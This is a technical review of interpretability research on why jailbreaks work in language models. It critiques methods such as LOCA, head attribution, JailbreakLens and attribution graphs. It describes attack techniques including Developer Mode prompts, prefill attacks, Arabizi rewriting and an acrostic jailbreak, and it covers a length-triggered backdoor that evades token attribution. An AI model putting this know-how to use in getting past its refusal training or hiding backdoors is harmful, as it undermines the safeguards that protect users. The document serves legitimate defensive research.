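| Llama-3.1-8B | 225 | Early layers, with 100% success at layer 7 | 6 to 8 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 438 (140 tested) | From layer 36 | 9 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 334 | Generally by layer 10 | 12 |
| Qwen3-8B | 222 | Layer 22 | 10 |

The sample sizes are slightly uncertain, because the caption of the main results figure for Llama and Gemma-3 gives 50 requests. A few attack methods also probably account for most of the successful jailbreaks of Llama-3.1-8B. In Kirch and colleagues' own tests on that model, the median method succeeded 4% of the time and the best, a "developer mode" prompt, 40%.

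Kumar and Ahuja compared LOCA with two earlier methods, which usually failed to restore refusal even after 20 changes. Both methods choose all their features at once and average the gradient over tokens. *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal* (Lee, Breck and Arditi, 2025) looks for early features that push the model's later state along the refusal direction. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Yeo, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) first collects features that point in nearly the same direction as refusal, then ranks them by their effect on the output.

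The comparison is a little unfair to both groups, since neither designed its method to repair a jailbreak with a few changes at single tokens. Kumar and Ahuja had to adapt both methods considerably. Lee and colleagues studied three borderline prompts, including one asking for a strategy for hugging someone, and described them as "very cherry-picked". On the hugging prompt, they found a feature for sexual content, and adding it made Gemma-2-2B refuse.

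Removing parts of LOCA is a better test of its design. On Gemma-2, performance dropped when Kumar and Ahuja kept the token-specific estimates but stopped recomputing them, and the complete method also beat a version with neither token-specific estimates nor recomputing. Recomputing is slower, taking about 7 seconds for 20 changes compared with 2 seconds for the earlier methods, but this hardly matters for an investigation after the fact. The search takes the best single step each time, so it can miss two changes that work only together and is not guaranteed to find the smallest possible explanation.

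### From the request to the template tokens

The tokens that LOCA selects depend on the layer. In layer 3 of Llama, they are mostly in the user's message. In layer 7, they are not strongly concentrated in either the message or the template, and by layer 15 they have shifted toward the template, although some are still in the message. Gemma-2 shows a similar pattern. Kumar and Ahuja infer that the user's message determines the refusal signal in early layers and that the template tokens have more influence later.

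This fits the earlier evidence that refusal forms partly in the template tokens, but the architecture guarantees some of the shift. Each successive layer leaves fewer chances for attention to carry a change from the middle of the prompt to the last position, where the answer begins. The early timing is still informative, since layer 15 is only about halfway through Llama's 32 layers.

Kumar and Ahuja also report that the selected tokens are almost all punctuation by the middle layers. They count every template token as punctuation, even the word "assistant", so much of this result may just repeat the shift to the template. But some of the selected tokens within the message were real punctuation, including one in their case study.

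### A Developer Mode jailbreak

The case study concerns an AutoDAN prompt that told Llama to operate in a privileged "Developer Mode" and asked how to acquire firearms illegally. In layer 11, two changes were enough to restore refusal:

- At the template token "assistant", LOCA increased a feature that is active at that same token after harmful requests. The divergence was then 0.77.
- At a closing bracket and period in the jailbreak text, it decreased a feature that is active after requests to write code. The divergence fell to 0.04.

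Kumar and Ahuja conclude that the jailbreak suppressed a concept associated with harmful requests and made the prompt resemble a harmless coding task. Both claims are plausible, but increasing a harmful-request feature just before the answer is almost the same as restoring the refusal signal directly. The result confirms that the signal was missing without showing how the Developer Mode text removed it.

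An earlier layer should be more informative about that. In layer 3, LOCA needed five changes:

| Token | Where the feature is usually active | Change | Divergence afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of "fabricating" | Generic text with no clear pattern | −0.79 | 4.03 |
| "assistant" in the template | Text about newsletters, cookies and logins | −0.39 | 2.71 |
| Closing bracket and period | Periods in text about chemical companies | −0.87 | 0.99 |
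| Period | Periods in text about chemical companies | −1.20 | 0.77 |
| Template token that ends the user's turn | Harmless chat questions | +0.70 | 0.40 |

The word "fabricating" is part of an instruction to make up answers when the model lacks knowledge. Kumar and Ahuja reason that a complete answer would need website addresses, and they interpret the change as evidence that the model treats inventing these addresses as harmless. The feature's label does little to support this interpretation because the feature has no clear meaning. They seem to have based it mainly on the word at that position.

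The final change makes even less sense, because it strengthened a feature for harmless questions, yet the model then refused. Kumar and Ahuja acknowledge that they probably misread this feature. They may have misread the others too, since those labels seem more convincing mainly because they match what we expect.

### Refusals that match by one word

LOCA has to compute its target after every change, so it uses only the first output token. If a jailbroken answer begins with the same word as the refusal, the target may be almost satisfied before LOCA changes anything. Among successful jailbreaks, Kumar and Ahuja found this overlap in 102 of 1,018 pairs on Llama (10%) and 82 of 1,504 on Gemma-2 (5.5%).

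In one example, the model opened with "I cannot fulfill your request" and then answered anyway under a "Developer Mode" heading. In another, the jailbreak asked for several pieces of writing numbered with Roman numerals, so the answer began with the numeral "I", which matched the "I" of an ordinary refusal. Such cases come mostly from a few attack methods, so an investigator can anticipate most of them.

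For a more realistic check, Kumar and Ahuja used the HarmBench grader to judge complete answers to 50 jailbreaks on Llama. LOCA prevented more harmful answers than the two earlier methods at every layer. But they generated these answers after making all 20 changes, rather than stopping when the first token matched. The average of six changes therefore applies only to matching the first token, and some answers generated at that point might still have become harmful later. A grade of "not harmful" also includes answers that are incoherent or off topic.

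Yeo and colleagues had already found first-token attribution inadequate. When they ranked all SAE features by their effect on the first output token, suppressing the top features seldom made Gemma-2-2B or Llama-3.1-8B answer harmful requests. They attribute this to the method's focus on the immediate output token. They instead ranked only the ten features per layer closest to the refusal direction, then judged complete answers.

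A first-token target can also favor features that produce the opening word over features that detect harm. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) finds that, of several SAE features aligned with a probe's refusal direction, only one carries that direction's causal effect. This feature's direction matches the vocabulary of refusal openings, while the other features are only correlated with refusal. LOCA could easily select a feature like this in a late layer, and a reader might mistake it for one that detects harm in the request.

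### How far to trust a feature's name

Even an accurate label may not describe what LOCA changed. A label describes when a feature is active in the SAE, but LOCA changes the state's projection onto the feature's direction, $v \cdot h$, which other features can affect. Suppose a "code request" feature is inactive in both prompts, but the activation of another feature, whose direction has a cosine similarity of 0.3 with the code direction, differs between them by 5. The projection onto the code direction then differs by 1.5, which LOCA could record as a change in "code request" even though that feature was never active.

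The SAE may also have learned features that do not correspond to anything the model uses. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary SAEs with versions whose directions or activation patterns were fixed at or near random values. These versions scored almost as well as the ordinary SAEs on automatic interpretability tests (0.87 compared with 0.90) and slightly better on targeted edits of the model's behavior (0.73 compared with 0.72). A feature can therefore have a sensible label and a useful effect without being a real unit of the model's computation. The results do not show that trained features are meaningless, because in one version the directions could still move some way from their random starting points.

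LOCA chooses from so many directions that some could restore refusal regardless of what their labels mean. Kumar and Ahuja don't report a run with random directions. If LOCA also needed about six changes with random directions, the small number would be little evidence about the features.

Patching along one direction can also give misleading results, as Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) describe in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* Suppose a state has two coordinates. The first differs between the prompts but has no effect on the output, while the second can affect the output but is 0 in both prompts. If the refused prompt has the state (2, 0) and the jailbreak has (0, 0), copying the refused prompt's component along the diagonal direction into the jailbreak gives (1, 1). The second coordinate is now 1, which may change the answer. If the model then refuses, the patch appears to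 have restored a cause of refusal, but it has actually activated a pathway that neither prompt used.

Makelov and colleagues found this effect inside MLP layers and argue that the residual stream, where LOCA works, is less prone to it. The example still shows a limit to Kumar and Ahuja's view that patching keeps the internal state within its normal range, because copied values that are each normal may not be normal in combination.

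### Almost any token will do

LOCA's rule for pairing tokens is arbitrary, as Kumar and Ahuja say themselves. Repeating the words of a short request until they fill a long role-play produces pairs with no relation in meaning. They tried two alternatives on Llama, pairing message tokens by the similarity of their internal states and pairing them at random, and the results barely changed. (The template tokens still matched one to one.)

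This makes LOCA's performance more robust but its explanations less specific. If a random word of the refused request works as well as any other, a change at "fabricating" can't show that it lacked something present in the word it was paired with. Kumar and Ahuja suggest that most tokens in the refused request carry similar safety-related information. If so, the patches may insert a general signal of harm, and a different harmful request might work equally well.

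In *Auditing CoT Answer-Hijack Patches*, Tai (2026) used misleading prompts to make models answer math problems incorrectly, then tested how much the source of a patch matters. When the misleading text was a puzzle, inserting the internal state from a clean run of the same problem restored the right answer in 47% of cases on Qwen2.5-7B and 39% on Llama3-8B. A random vector did nearly as well on both models. Tai concludes that a successful patch identifies a useful place to intervene but does not prove that the copied content was responsible.

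A patch that restores refusal may also make the model refuse harmless prompts. *PatchBench* (Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues, 2026) tested four methods that steer models toward refusal, using jailbreaks that had worked on each model and harmless prompts with similar structure or wording. On Llama-3.1-8B, the simplest method raised refusals of the harmful prompts and their variants from 31% to 88%, but the share of similar harmless prompts that the model did not refuse fell from 97% to 48%. *PatchBench* did not test LOCA, but the same check would be useful there. If the two changes from layer 11 also made Llama refuse a harmless question in the Developer Mode frame, they would be a general trigger for refusal rather than an explanation of this attack.

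### Local causes and a shared refusal signal

The usual global explanation is that jailbreaks weaken the model's representation of harm or its refusal direction. LOCA's results do not refute this. Its explanations vary from prompt to prompt, but Kumar and Ahuja interpret only one jailbreak in detail, and the largest part of that explanation in layer 11 is a suppressed response to harmful requests. To show that jailbreaks succeed for different reasons, they would need to compare many explanations and find that jailbreaks of one kind share features that other kinds lack.

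Yeo and colleagues suggest how both views could be partly right. They found SAE features for seven categories of harm and separated the features shared by all the categories (7 in Gemma and 10 in Llama) from those specific to some. Changing the shared features disrupted refusal much more than changing the specific ones. Suppressing the specific features weakened the shared ones by about half, while suppressing random features weakened them by 5% in Gemma and 19% in Llama. The specific features therefore seem to represent kinds of harm and contribute to a common refusal signal. Joad and colleagues also use SAEs to separate shared from category-specific refusal features, but only at the position where the model commits to a response.

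Yeo and colleagues found that the shared features were 73% weaker in Gemma and 40% weaker in Llama during successful jailbreaks than when the same request was made openly. In failed jailbreaks, these features were only 18% and 10% weaker. The category-specific features also weakened in successful jailbreaks, by 49% in Gemma but only 10% in Llama. Jailbreaks could therefore reduce a common signal in different ways. Part of this agreement comes from the method, because Yeo and colleagues considered only features that already pointed close to the refusal direction.

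Kirch and colleagues give more direct evidence against a single cause. Their probes for predicting jailbreak success often fail on attack methods missing from the training data. Changes of script are another exception. In *Recoverable but Unused*, Bin Safi (2026) rewrote harmful Arabic requests in Arabizi, the informal spelling of Arabic in Latin letters. Llama-3.1-8B refused 91% of the Arabic versions but only 11.5% of the Arabizi ones. Across ten models, though, 64% of the answers to the Arabizi requests were off topic, and few contained usable harmful material. The models could often recover the meaning when asked. Qwen3-4B did so in 78.5% of trials but refused only 5% of the requests. Having the models decode a rewritten request before answering increased refusals in 11 of 15 conditions.

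In these cases, the attack may not have suppressed refusal, because the model never treated the text as the original request. LOCA would still have a refused prompt to copy from and could probably restore the refusal, but its explanation might list a missing harm feature when the more useful finding is that the model did not act on a meaning it could recover.

Removing a refusal direction had uneven effects even within one model. When Bin Safi removed the direction computed from Arabic prompts, Gemma-2-9B no longer refused any of the Arabizi requests it had previously refused. Removing the direction computed from English prompts reversed only 29% of its refusals of requests in Leetspeak, which replaces some letters with digits. A global explanation based on the Arabizi results would have been wrong for most of the Leetspeak refusals.

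## Tracing attacks through heads, circuits and attribution graphs

LOCA can restore refusal by changing a few features in one layer, but it does not show how the jailbreak text altered those features. Other researchers have tried to trace the text's influence from the prompt to the start of the answer, through individual attention heads or a graph of internal features.

### Dividing a head's output among tokens

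An attention head's output is a sum of vectors $f(x_j)$, one per token, multiplied by the attention weights $\alpha_j$. Once the weights are fixed, the output therefore divides exactly among the input tokens. At a position near the end of the prompt, the head's contribution along the refusal direction $r$ is

$$s = r \cdot \sum_j \alpha_j f(x_j) = \sum_j \alpha_j \,\big(r \cdot f(x_j)\big),$$

and each term of the last sum belongs to one token.

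Heads differ in their usual output, so *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* rescales the terms using the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the head's projections on benign prompts:

$$z_j = \alpha_j \,\frac{r \cdot f(x_j) - \mu}{\sigma}.$$

The attention weights add up to 1, so the token scores add up to $(s-\mu)/\sigma$. A total of −2 means the head contributes two standard deviations less to refusal than it does on an average benign prompt.

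Although the division is exact, it does not predict what deleting a token would do. Suppose a head gives the harmful request an attention weight of 0.3 and the jailbreak text a weight of 0.7, and their projections onto the refusal direction are 2 and −1. Leaving out the rescaling, the request contributes 0.6 and the jailbreak text −0.7, for a total of −0.1. If we delete the jailbreak text, all the attention goes to the request and the total becomes 2.0. This change of 2.1 is three times the size of the jailbreak text's score, because that text had also been taking attention away from the request. The researchers did not check their token scores against deletions.

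### Heads that jailbreaks suppress and heads that they activate

The study focuses on Llama-3-8B and Llama-2-7B. From about 10,000 attack attempts, including GCG, AutoDAN, PAIR and many-example prompts, the researchers kept cases where the model refused the plain request but answered the jailbreak. This left 176 pairs for Llama-3-8B and 378 for Llama-2-7B.

They looked for heads whose refusal scores overlapped by less than half both between benign and harmful prompts and between harmful prompts and successful jailbreaks. They called a head adversarially compromised if jailbreaks lowered its average score and safety-aligned if jailbreaks raised it. Llama-3-8B had 21 compromised and 17 safety-aligned heads among the 416 they analyzed. Most of the compromised heads were in layers 0 to 3, while the safety-aligned heads were mainly in layers 5 to 12.

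These numbers depend heavily on the cutoff. With a maximum overlap of 0.4 instead of 0.5, Llama-3-8B has 7 compromised and 8 safety-aligned heads, and with 0.6 it has 45 and 51.

When the researchers divided the scores among tokens, they found that the added jailbreak text accounted for the difference. Its median contribution was about −1.5 in the compromised heads and +1.5 in the safety-aligned ones. The words of the original request had medians within 0.15 of zero in both groups. The researchers conclude that a jailbreak selectively suppresses some heads without erasing the model's representation of harm.

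Part of this contrast follows from how they chose the heads. They had already sorted the heads by whether jailbreaks lowered or raised the total, so the score for some part of the prompt had to differ between the groups. The near-zero scores for the request are also ambiguous, because each score includes the attention weight. A short request inside a long role-play may get so little attention that its contribution is small even in a head that would respond strongly to it.

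The direction used to score early heads is another weak point. The refusal direction appears clearly only in the middle layers, so the researchers trace it backwards through the weights of the heads in between, ignoring the MLPs. As printed, their algorithm follows only routes that pass through a head in every layer, so it omits the direct route along the residual stream, which carries an early head's output to the middle layers unchanged. A low score for a head in layer 1 may therefore not mean that it contributes less to refusal.

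The causal tests partly make up for this. The researchers took harmful requests that the model had refused and pushed the outputs of compromised heads against their assigned refusal directions. Changing 8 heads in Llama-3-8B raised the ASR from 0% to 95.0%, and changing all 21 raised it to 99.5%, compared with 4.0% for 21 random heads. In Llama-2-7B, the ASR was 83.7% for the compromised heads and 10.2% for random ones. Llama-3-70B needed about 40 heads to pass 95%.

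Suppressing these heads is therefore enough to bypass refusal, but the researchers acknowledge that real jailbreaks may also work in other ways. A more direct test would restore the heads' normal outputs during a successful jailbreak and check whether the model refuses. The random control may also be too weak. The algorithm does not scale the directions to a common length, so some heads may have received a much stronger push than others.

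The evidence for the safety-aligned heads is weaker. Suppressing them during jailbreaks lowered the average activation in the middle layers by 18% in Llama-2-7B and 14% in Llama-3-8B, which leaves most of the persistent signal unexplained. The signal is also less robust than the paper's title suggests, since the jailbreaks had already reduced it to 56% of its normal level for harmful requests in Llama-2-7B and 72% in Llama-3-8B.

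### JailbreakLens and JailbreakScope

*JailbreakLens* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2024) aims to link changes in a model's internal representations to changes in particular components. *JailbreakScope* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026), published at the USENIX Security conference, is evidently a revised version, with the same seven authors, almost the same abstract and the same seven kinds of attack on five models. Its results are therefore not an independent replication. The revision is also more careful about causes. Its abstract drops a phrase from the 2024 version that presented circuit analysis as uncovering the causes of the model's deception.

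The method has three steps:

1. Train a probe on the model's state at the last prompt token to separate harmful prompts from safe ones. The probability that it assigns to "safe" is the prompt's safety score.
2. Translate the probe's direction into words. In Llama-2-7B, the safe end corresponds to words such as "Sure" and the harmful end to words such as "Sorry".
3. Measure how much each head or MLP directly favors "Sorry" over "Sure" in the output, and pick out the components with unusually high or low values.

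For a component with output $F_c$, the refusal score in step 3 is

$$rs_c = F_c \cdot u_{\text{Sorry}} - F_c \cdot u_{\text{Sure}},$$

where $u$ is the vector that the model uses to compute a word's output score. In Llama-2-7B, one head in layer 21 stood out for refusal and one in layer 26 for affirmation.

This seems to conflict with the previous study, which found most of the same model's compromised heads in its first few layers. The methods explain the difference. The score above counts only a component's direct effect on the output words, so an early head that acts through later ones scores close to zero. The previous study did not analyze any heads after layer 14. The early heads may well influence the late ones, but neither study traced a connection between them.

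He et al. then measured both heads during jailbreak attacks. In the table, a value of 1 is the affirmation head's average on safe prompts or the refusal head's average on harmful prompts.

| Prompt on Llama-2-7B | Affirmation head | Refusal head |
|---|---|---|
| Safe request | 1.00 | −0.08 |
| Plain harmful request | −0.02 | 1.00 |
| GCG (optimized suffix) | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| PAIR (rewriting by another LLM) | 0.98 | 1.00 |
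| DeepInception (nested fiction) | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| ReNeLLM (request embedded in another task) | 1.00 | 0.38 |
| CodeChameleon (code completion) | 1.00 | 0.48 |
| GPTFuzz (variations on human-written templates) | 0.07 | 0.28 |
| AutoDAN (evolved fluent prompts) | 0.02 | 0.76 |

The table does not support the paper's conclusion that every attack suppresses the refusal components and strengthens the affirmative ones. GCG and PAIR leave the refusal head almost unchanged, at 0.9997, and seem to work by adding a competing signal for "Sure". GPTFuzz weakens the refusal head but hardly activates the affirmation head. A defense that monitored only the refusal head would miss GCG and PAIR on this model.

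Across the five models, the safety score correlated with the combined shift in the two kinds of component, with coefficients from 0.64 to 0.79. Some correlation is expected because He and colleagues used the probe to choose the words, then used those words to choose the components. They measured how strongly the components responded to jailbreaks but did not alter the components, so these results do not show whether the shift in the components changed the safety score or the reverse.

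Cases where the two measurements disagree may be more informative. For the same shift in the components, prompts that the model refused before giving the harmful content had lower safety scores than prompts it answered directly. He and colleagues suggest that the model still detects the harm and so begins by refusing. In one AutoDAN example, the refusal head was strongly active for the first few output tokens, then weakened, and the model then began to help.

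However, these cases were not evenly spread across the attacks. If most came from one or two methods, the lower safety scores could reflect the style of those prompts rather than a general property of delayed compliance.

### Continuing a sentence or refusing

*The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal* (Deng, Yang et al., 2026) compares a refused prompt with a jailbreak that differs only in the position of one phrase. Both contain a harmful request and this phrase, which is the opening of a helpful answer. In the refused prompt, the phrase is inside the user's message. In the jailbreak, a form of prefill attack, it comes after the marker that ends the user's turn, so the model treats it as the start of its own answer. Moving the phrase raised the attack success rate on Llama-2-7B from 0% to between 16% and 58% on three benchmarks.

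This comparison is cleaner than most because the wording is identical, so topic and style cannot explain the difference. Deng and colleagues suspected that safety training conflicts with the model's basic tendency to continue a text, and they looked for attention heads responsible for each side.

They ranked the heads by path patching, which copies one head's output from one run of the model into another and measures the effect on the final probabilities. Their score is

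$$\Delta = KL(P_{\text{refused}} \,\|\, P_{\text{jailbreak}}) - KL(P_{\text{refused}} \,\|\, P_{\text{patched}}).$$

The paper's description of this step doesn't match its formula. The paper says that the copying went from the jailbreak into the refused prompt. In that case, a head with no influence would leave the refused run unchanged, so the second term would be zero and the head would get the highest possible score. The formula makes sense only if the copying went the other way.

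Deng and colleagues then set the outputs of the ten highest-ranked heads to zero, one at a time. They called a head a safety head if zeroing it raised the ASR and a continuation head if zeroing it lowered the ASR. The table shows how removing three heads together affected the jailbreak's ASR on Llama-2-7B.

| Heads removed | AdvBench | JailbreakBench | MaliciousInstruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.0% | 24.0% | 58.0% |
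| Three safety heads | 34.0% | 38.0% | 75.0% |
| Three continuation heads | 11.2% | 20.0% | 44.0% |
| Three random heads | 15.6% | 23.0% | 58.0% |

The random heads are a useful control, but the directions of the other changes were partly guaranteed, because Deng and colleagues had classified the heads by the same test on the same benchmarks. The sizes of the changes are more informative. Removing the continuation heads prevented only 17% to 30% of the successful attacks, so most of the jailbreak's effect does not depend on these three heads.

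Amplifying the heads had larger effects. Multiplying the outputs of three safety heads by five cut the ASR on MaliciousInstruct from 58% to 16%, and doing the same to three continuation heads raised it to 92%. Outputs scaled this much are far outside the heads' normal range. The ASR was also based on matching rules applied to the first 32 generated tokens, which may miss answers that turn into refusals later.

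The safety heads seem to function differently across models. Deng and colleagues asked the models to judge, yes or no, whether requests were harmful. When they removed the safety heads from Llama-2-7B, the share of harmful requests it recognized fell from 89.0% to 51.5%. Removing them from Qwen2.5-7B had no effect, but multiplying their outputs by five lowered recognition from 97.1% to 44.6%. Deng and colleagues infer that the heads help Llama recognize harm, whereas in Qwen they mainly produce refusals and, when amplified, push the model toward answering "No".

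### How an attribution graph works

Studying a few heads leaves out the MLPs and most of the connections between components. An attribution graph is meant to show the whole computation behind one output token. *Circuit Tracing*, published by Anthropic in 2025, builds these graphs from a replacement model, which swaps the MLPs for more interpretable components.

These components are transcoders. An SAE learns to rewrite a model's activations, while a transcoder learns to imitate what an MLP does to its input, again using a small number of active features. The imitation is imperfect, so the method adds an error term $e(x)$ for whatever the transcoder $T$ missed:

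$$\text{MLP}(x) = T(x) + e(x).$$

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) describes the next step, which is to fix the attention patterns and normalization factors at their values for the prompt. This removes the remaining nonlinear steps between features, so one feature's influence on another is a simple product.

The graph has four kinds of node: the embeddings of the input tokens, the active features at each layer and position, the error terms, and the possible output tokens. An edge from node $s$ to node $t$ has the weight $A_{s \to t} = a_s w_{s \to t}$, where $a_s$ is the activation of the source and $w_{s \to t}$ the strength of the connection. As *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) explains, the total input to a node is exactly the sum of its incoming edges,

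$$h_t = \sum_s A_{s \to t}.$$

An investigator can start at an output word such as "Sure", follow the strongest edges back toward the prompt, and remove the weak ones to keep the graph readable.

### Where the trail ends

An error term has outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so backward tracing stops there. If a feature that promotes compliance has a total input of 3.0, with 0.8 from other features, 0.4 from token embeddings and 1.8 from errors, the graph leaves 60% of the input unexplained. If a role-play frame acted mainly through the 1.8 from errors, an investigator might blame a minor route because it has readable labels.

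The error terms also make the replacement model match the original on the chosen prompt, no matter how poor the transcoders are. A close match is therefore not evidence that the features explain the answer.

An attribution graph can leave much of an attack unexplained. Zenity Labs, a security research group, traced one injection-style prompt through a 36-layer model. The graph had a completeness score of 0.87, which means that about 87% of the input to its nodes, weighted by their influence on the output, came from readable nodes (features or embeddings) rather than errors. But its replacement score was only 0.45, so less than half of the influence from the prompt to the output ran entirely through readable nodes. The replacement score is lower because small gaps accumulate along a route. If 87% of the influence is readable at each step, only $0.87^6 \approx 43\%$ remains readable after six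 steps.

Because the attention patterns are fixed, the graph also can't show why a head attended to particular tokens, only what information it moved from them. Suffix jailbreaks seem to work largely by changing attention, and the graph doesn't explain that change.

An attribution graph explains only one prompt, because the error terms, attention patterns and set of active features all belong to that input, and changing a few words can change all of them. *DifFRACT* (2026), which applies the method to image generators, states that each of its graphs explains one feature at one position and one step of the process, not a whole image. A researcher has to compare graphs of many attacks to claim that a route is typical of jailbreaks.

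### One jailbreak in Claude 3.5 Haiku

The best-known attribution graph of a jailbreak is in Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (March 2025). The prompt hid a dangerous word in the first letters of the words in a harmless phrase, then asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to combine the letters and explain how to make what they spelled. The model spelled out the word, began to give instructions, then stopped and refused.

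In the graph, separate groups of features extracted the letters and contributed them directly to the output. The researchers found no sign that the model had first combined the letters into the dangerous concept, so nothing triggered a refusal until the word appeared in its answer. Even then, features that keep a sentence grammatical and consistent pushed the model to finish the sentence, and it refused at the start of the next one.

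This explanation is more specific than a weak refusal signal, and it accounts for the timing. It resembles the conflict that Deng and colleagues describe between continuing a text and refusing. But it concerns one prompt and one model, and the researchers reported that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Most jailbreaks do not hide a word in this way, so they probably do not work by the same route.

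### Comparing graphs of thirty attacks

*Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs* (Wagle, Uddin and colleagues, 2026) compares attribution graphs across several attacks. It pairs 30 benign prompts with 30 attack prompts on Llama-2-7B. Its main graphs cover only layers 0 to 5 of the model's 32, and only 4 of the 30 attacks succeeded.

Of four measures of how the graphs changed, only path rerouting had a significant correlation with attack success, at 0.461 ($p = 0.010$). The number of suppressed features had no clear relationship with success. Path rerouting takes the 20 strongest paths in the benign graph, multiplies the edge weights $w$ along each path $p$, and measures how much the product changes under attack:

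$$R(p) = \frac{|A_{\text{attack}}(p) - A_{\text{benign}}(p)|}{A_{\text{benign}}(p)}, \qquad A(p) = \prod_{\text{edges of } p} w.$$

Wagle and colleagues conclude that successful jailbreaks route computation around safety mechanisms. But the measure covers only paths that were already in the benign graph, and small changes in edge strength multiply. If each of five edges became 20% stronger, the score would be $1.2^5 - 1 = 1.49$, the same as the highest score among the four successful attacks, even if the computation took no new route.

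The graphs also cannot show how the influence of jailbreak text reaches the start of the answer, which is the most important step in a jailbreak. That influence has to move between token positions, but the graphs' edges connect only features at the same position.

When Wagle and colleagues extended the graphs to layers 0 to 15, the correlation fell to 0.213 ($p = 0.258$), and the rerouting scores of individual prompts were almost unrelated to the earlier ones. They attribute this to poor transcoders in the added layers and maintain that the original result came from layers with consistently good ones. Their own measurements contradict the second claim. The transcoder for layer 3, which was in the main analysis, explained only 21% of the variance, the lowest share of any layer, and the one for layer 5 explained 44%.

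Error terms concealed these gaps. On ten samples, the KL divergence between the replacement model's output and the original model's was 0.0014 with the error terms and 46.96 without them. Wagle and colleagues present this as a reason to include the terms, but it also means the readable features alone did not come close to reproducing the model's behavior.

A larger test with 500 pairs was inconclusive because the benign and harmful prompts were on unrelated topics. Their graphs shared no usable paths, and the rerouting score was exactly zero for every pair. Comparing a jailbreak with the refused version of the same request would hold the topic constant and avoid this problem.

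Wagle and colleagues then tried to reverse each of the four successful attacks by zeroing the three features whose activation had increased the most. This did not restore refusal in any case, although they report in the abstract that targeted interventions improved robustness.

They suggest that jailbreaks spread their effects over many redundant features, of which the top three made up only about 15% of the new activation. This cannot fully explain the failures, because one of the four attacks had only three new features in the graph, and removing all of them still failed. The cause there must have been something the graph did not count as new, such as a suppressed feature, an error term or a later layer. The features may also have been poorly chosen, since a strongly active feature can have little effect on the output. LOCA, which chooses features by their estimated effect on the answer,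 had more success on a newer Llama model.

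## Testing whether an explanation is true

An explanation of a jailbreak can name specific tokens, heads or features and still be wrong, as the failed repairs by Wagle and colleagues suggest. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reflects how the model produced its output. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) gives a stricter definition for attribution scores. The scores must predict the effects of a stated set of interventions to within a stated tolerance, and the interventions must produce inputs like those in the model's training data. Gradients tend to fail the first condition, and deletion tends to fail the second because it leaves unnatural text.

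Several tests can help to separate a cause from a plausible story, and each supports a different conclusion:

| Test | What passing it shows | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery of a planted trigger | The method can find causes of that kind | Whether it finds other kinds |
| Necessity: remove the part and the attack fails | This attack depends on the part | Whether the removal simply damaged the prompt or the model |
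| Sufficiency: insert the part and the attack works | The part can produce the behavior in that setting | Whether the original attack worked the same way |
| Comparison with random tokens of equal number | The chosen tokens matter more than typical ones | How they act |
| Prediction on unseen attacks | The explanation captures something the attacks share | Whether the shared property is a cause |
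| Agreement between methods | The result does not depend on one method's quirks | Whether the methods share an error |

### Planting a trigger and looking for it

Nobody knows in advance why an ordinary jailbreak works. Researchers can instead train a model to respond to a trigger they choose, then check whether an attribution method finds that trigger.

Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, developed an early version of this test for text classifiers. They added training examples in which made-up tokens determined the label. Sometimes one token was enough, and sometimes the label depended on a second token or on the order of two tokens. They then checked that the models used the tokens. Models trained on the altered data scored at least 99.7% on examples whose labels could be determined only from the tokens, while models trained on the original data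 scored 50%. A good saliency method should therefore rank the made-up tokens first.

Some of the most popular versions of these methods did badly even on simple triggers, and details such as how to turn a gradient into a single number made a large difference. The methods also disagreed on ordinary text. In one film review, the gradient norm gave an actor's name the highest score of any word, two other methods gave it the lowest, and integrated gradients put it in the middle. These results come from small classifiers, so the ranking of methods may not hold for current chat models.

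A more recent example involves backdoors, hidden behaviors that an attacker trains into a model and later activates with a trigger. In *MetaBackdoor*, Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026) first planted an ordinary backdoor that made a model give a chosen label to any news article beginning with a particular short token. Integrated gradients correctly put most of the attribution on that token.

Wen and colleagues then used input length as the trigger, so the model gave the chosen label to any article of at least 90 tokens, whatever it said. This time, integrated gradients gave only a diffuse hint, with higher scores around and after the 90-token threshold. Someone who saw only these scores might have made up an explanation based on the words there. The researchers treated the pattern as a correlation and ran controlled interventions next.

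They took articles of 30 to 60 tokens, too short to activate the backdoor, and changed the position numbers that tell the model where each token is:

| Input to Gemma-3-4B | Share given the chosen label |
|---|---|
| Short article, unchanged | 24.2% |
| All positions raised by 40 or by 80 | 24.2% |
| Distances between positions doubled | 81.7% |
| Distances between positions tripled | 100% |
| Real article of at least 95 tokens | 100% |

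The 24.2% is how often the chosen label was correct. Raising every position by the same amount had no effect, but stretching the distances between positions activated the backdoor without any change to the text. This makes sense because tripling the distances makes a 30-token article span 87 positions, almost as many as a 90-token article. In a separate test, adding 50 dummy tokens that the model could not attend to had no effect. The trigger is therefore the relative distance between the tokens the model attends to. Stretching the distances in a clean model would be a useful further control, because distorted positions might favor one label for other reasons.

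Scores for individual tokens cannot easily represent length as a cause, because length is not a property of any single token. The same problem could arise with a many-example jailbreak if its success depended on the number of examples.

Wen and colleagues also trained probes to tell long inputs from short ones. In the backdoored model, the probes separated them perfectly at every layer. In a clean model, which had no backdoor tied to length, a probe still reached an AUROC of 0.90 at layer 34, so a successful probe alone would not reveal the backdoor.

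### Removing a cause and inserting it

*Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) tests necessity by blanking the highest-scoring tokens and measuring how far the probability of the output falls. It tests sufficiency by blanking everything except those tokens and measuring how much of the probability remains. For a jailbreak, the harmful request has to stay in the prompt in both tests, because no answer could count as harmful without it.

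Using both the removal test and the keep-only test can reveal how the parts of a prompt work together. If a prompt has two interchangeable role-play frames, removing one has little effect, and keeping only one is enough for the attack to work. If two parts work only in combination, removing either stops the attack, and keeping only one is not enough.

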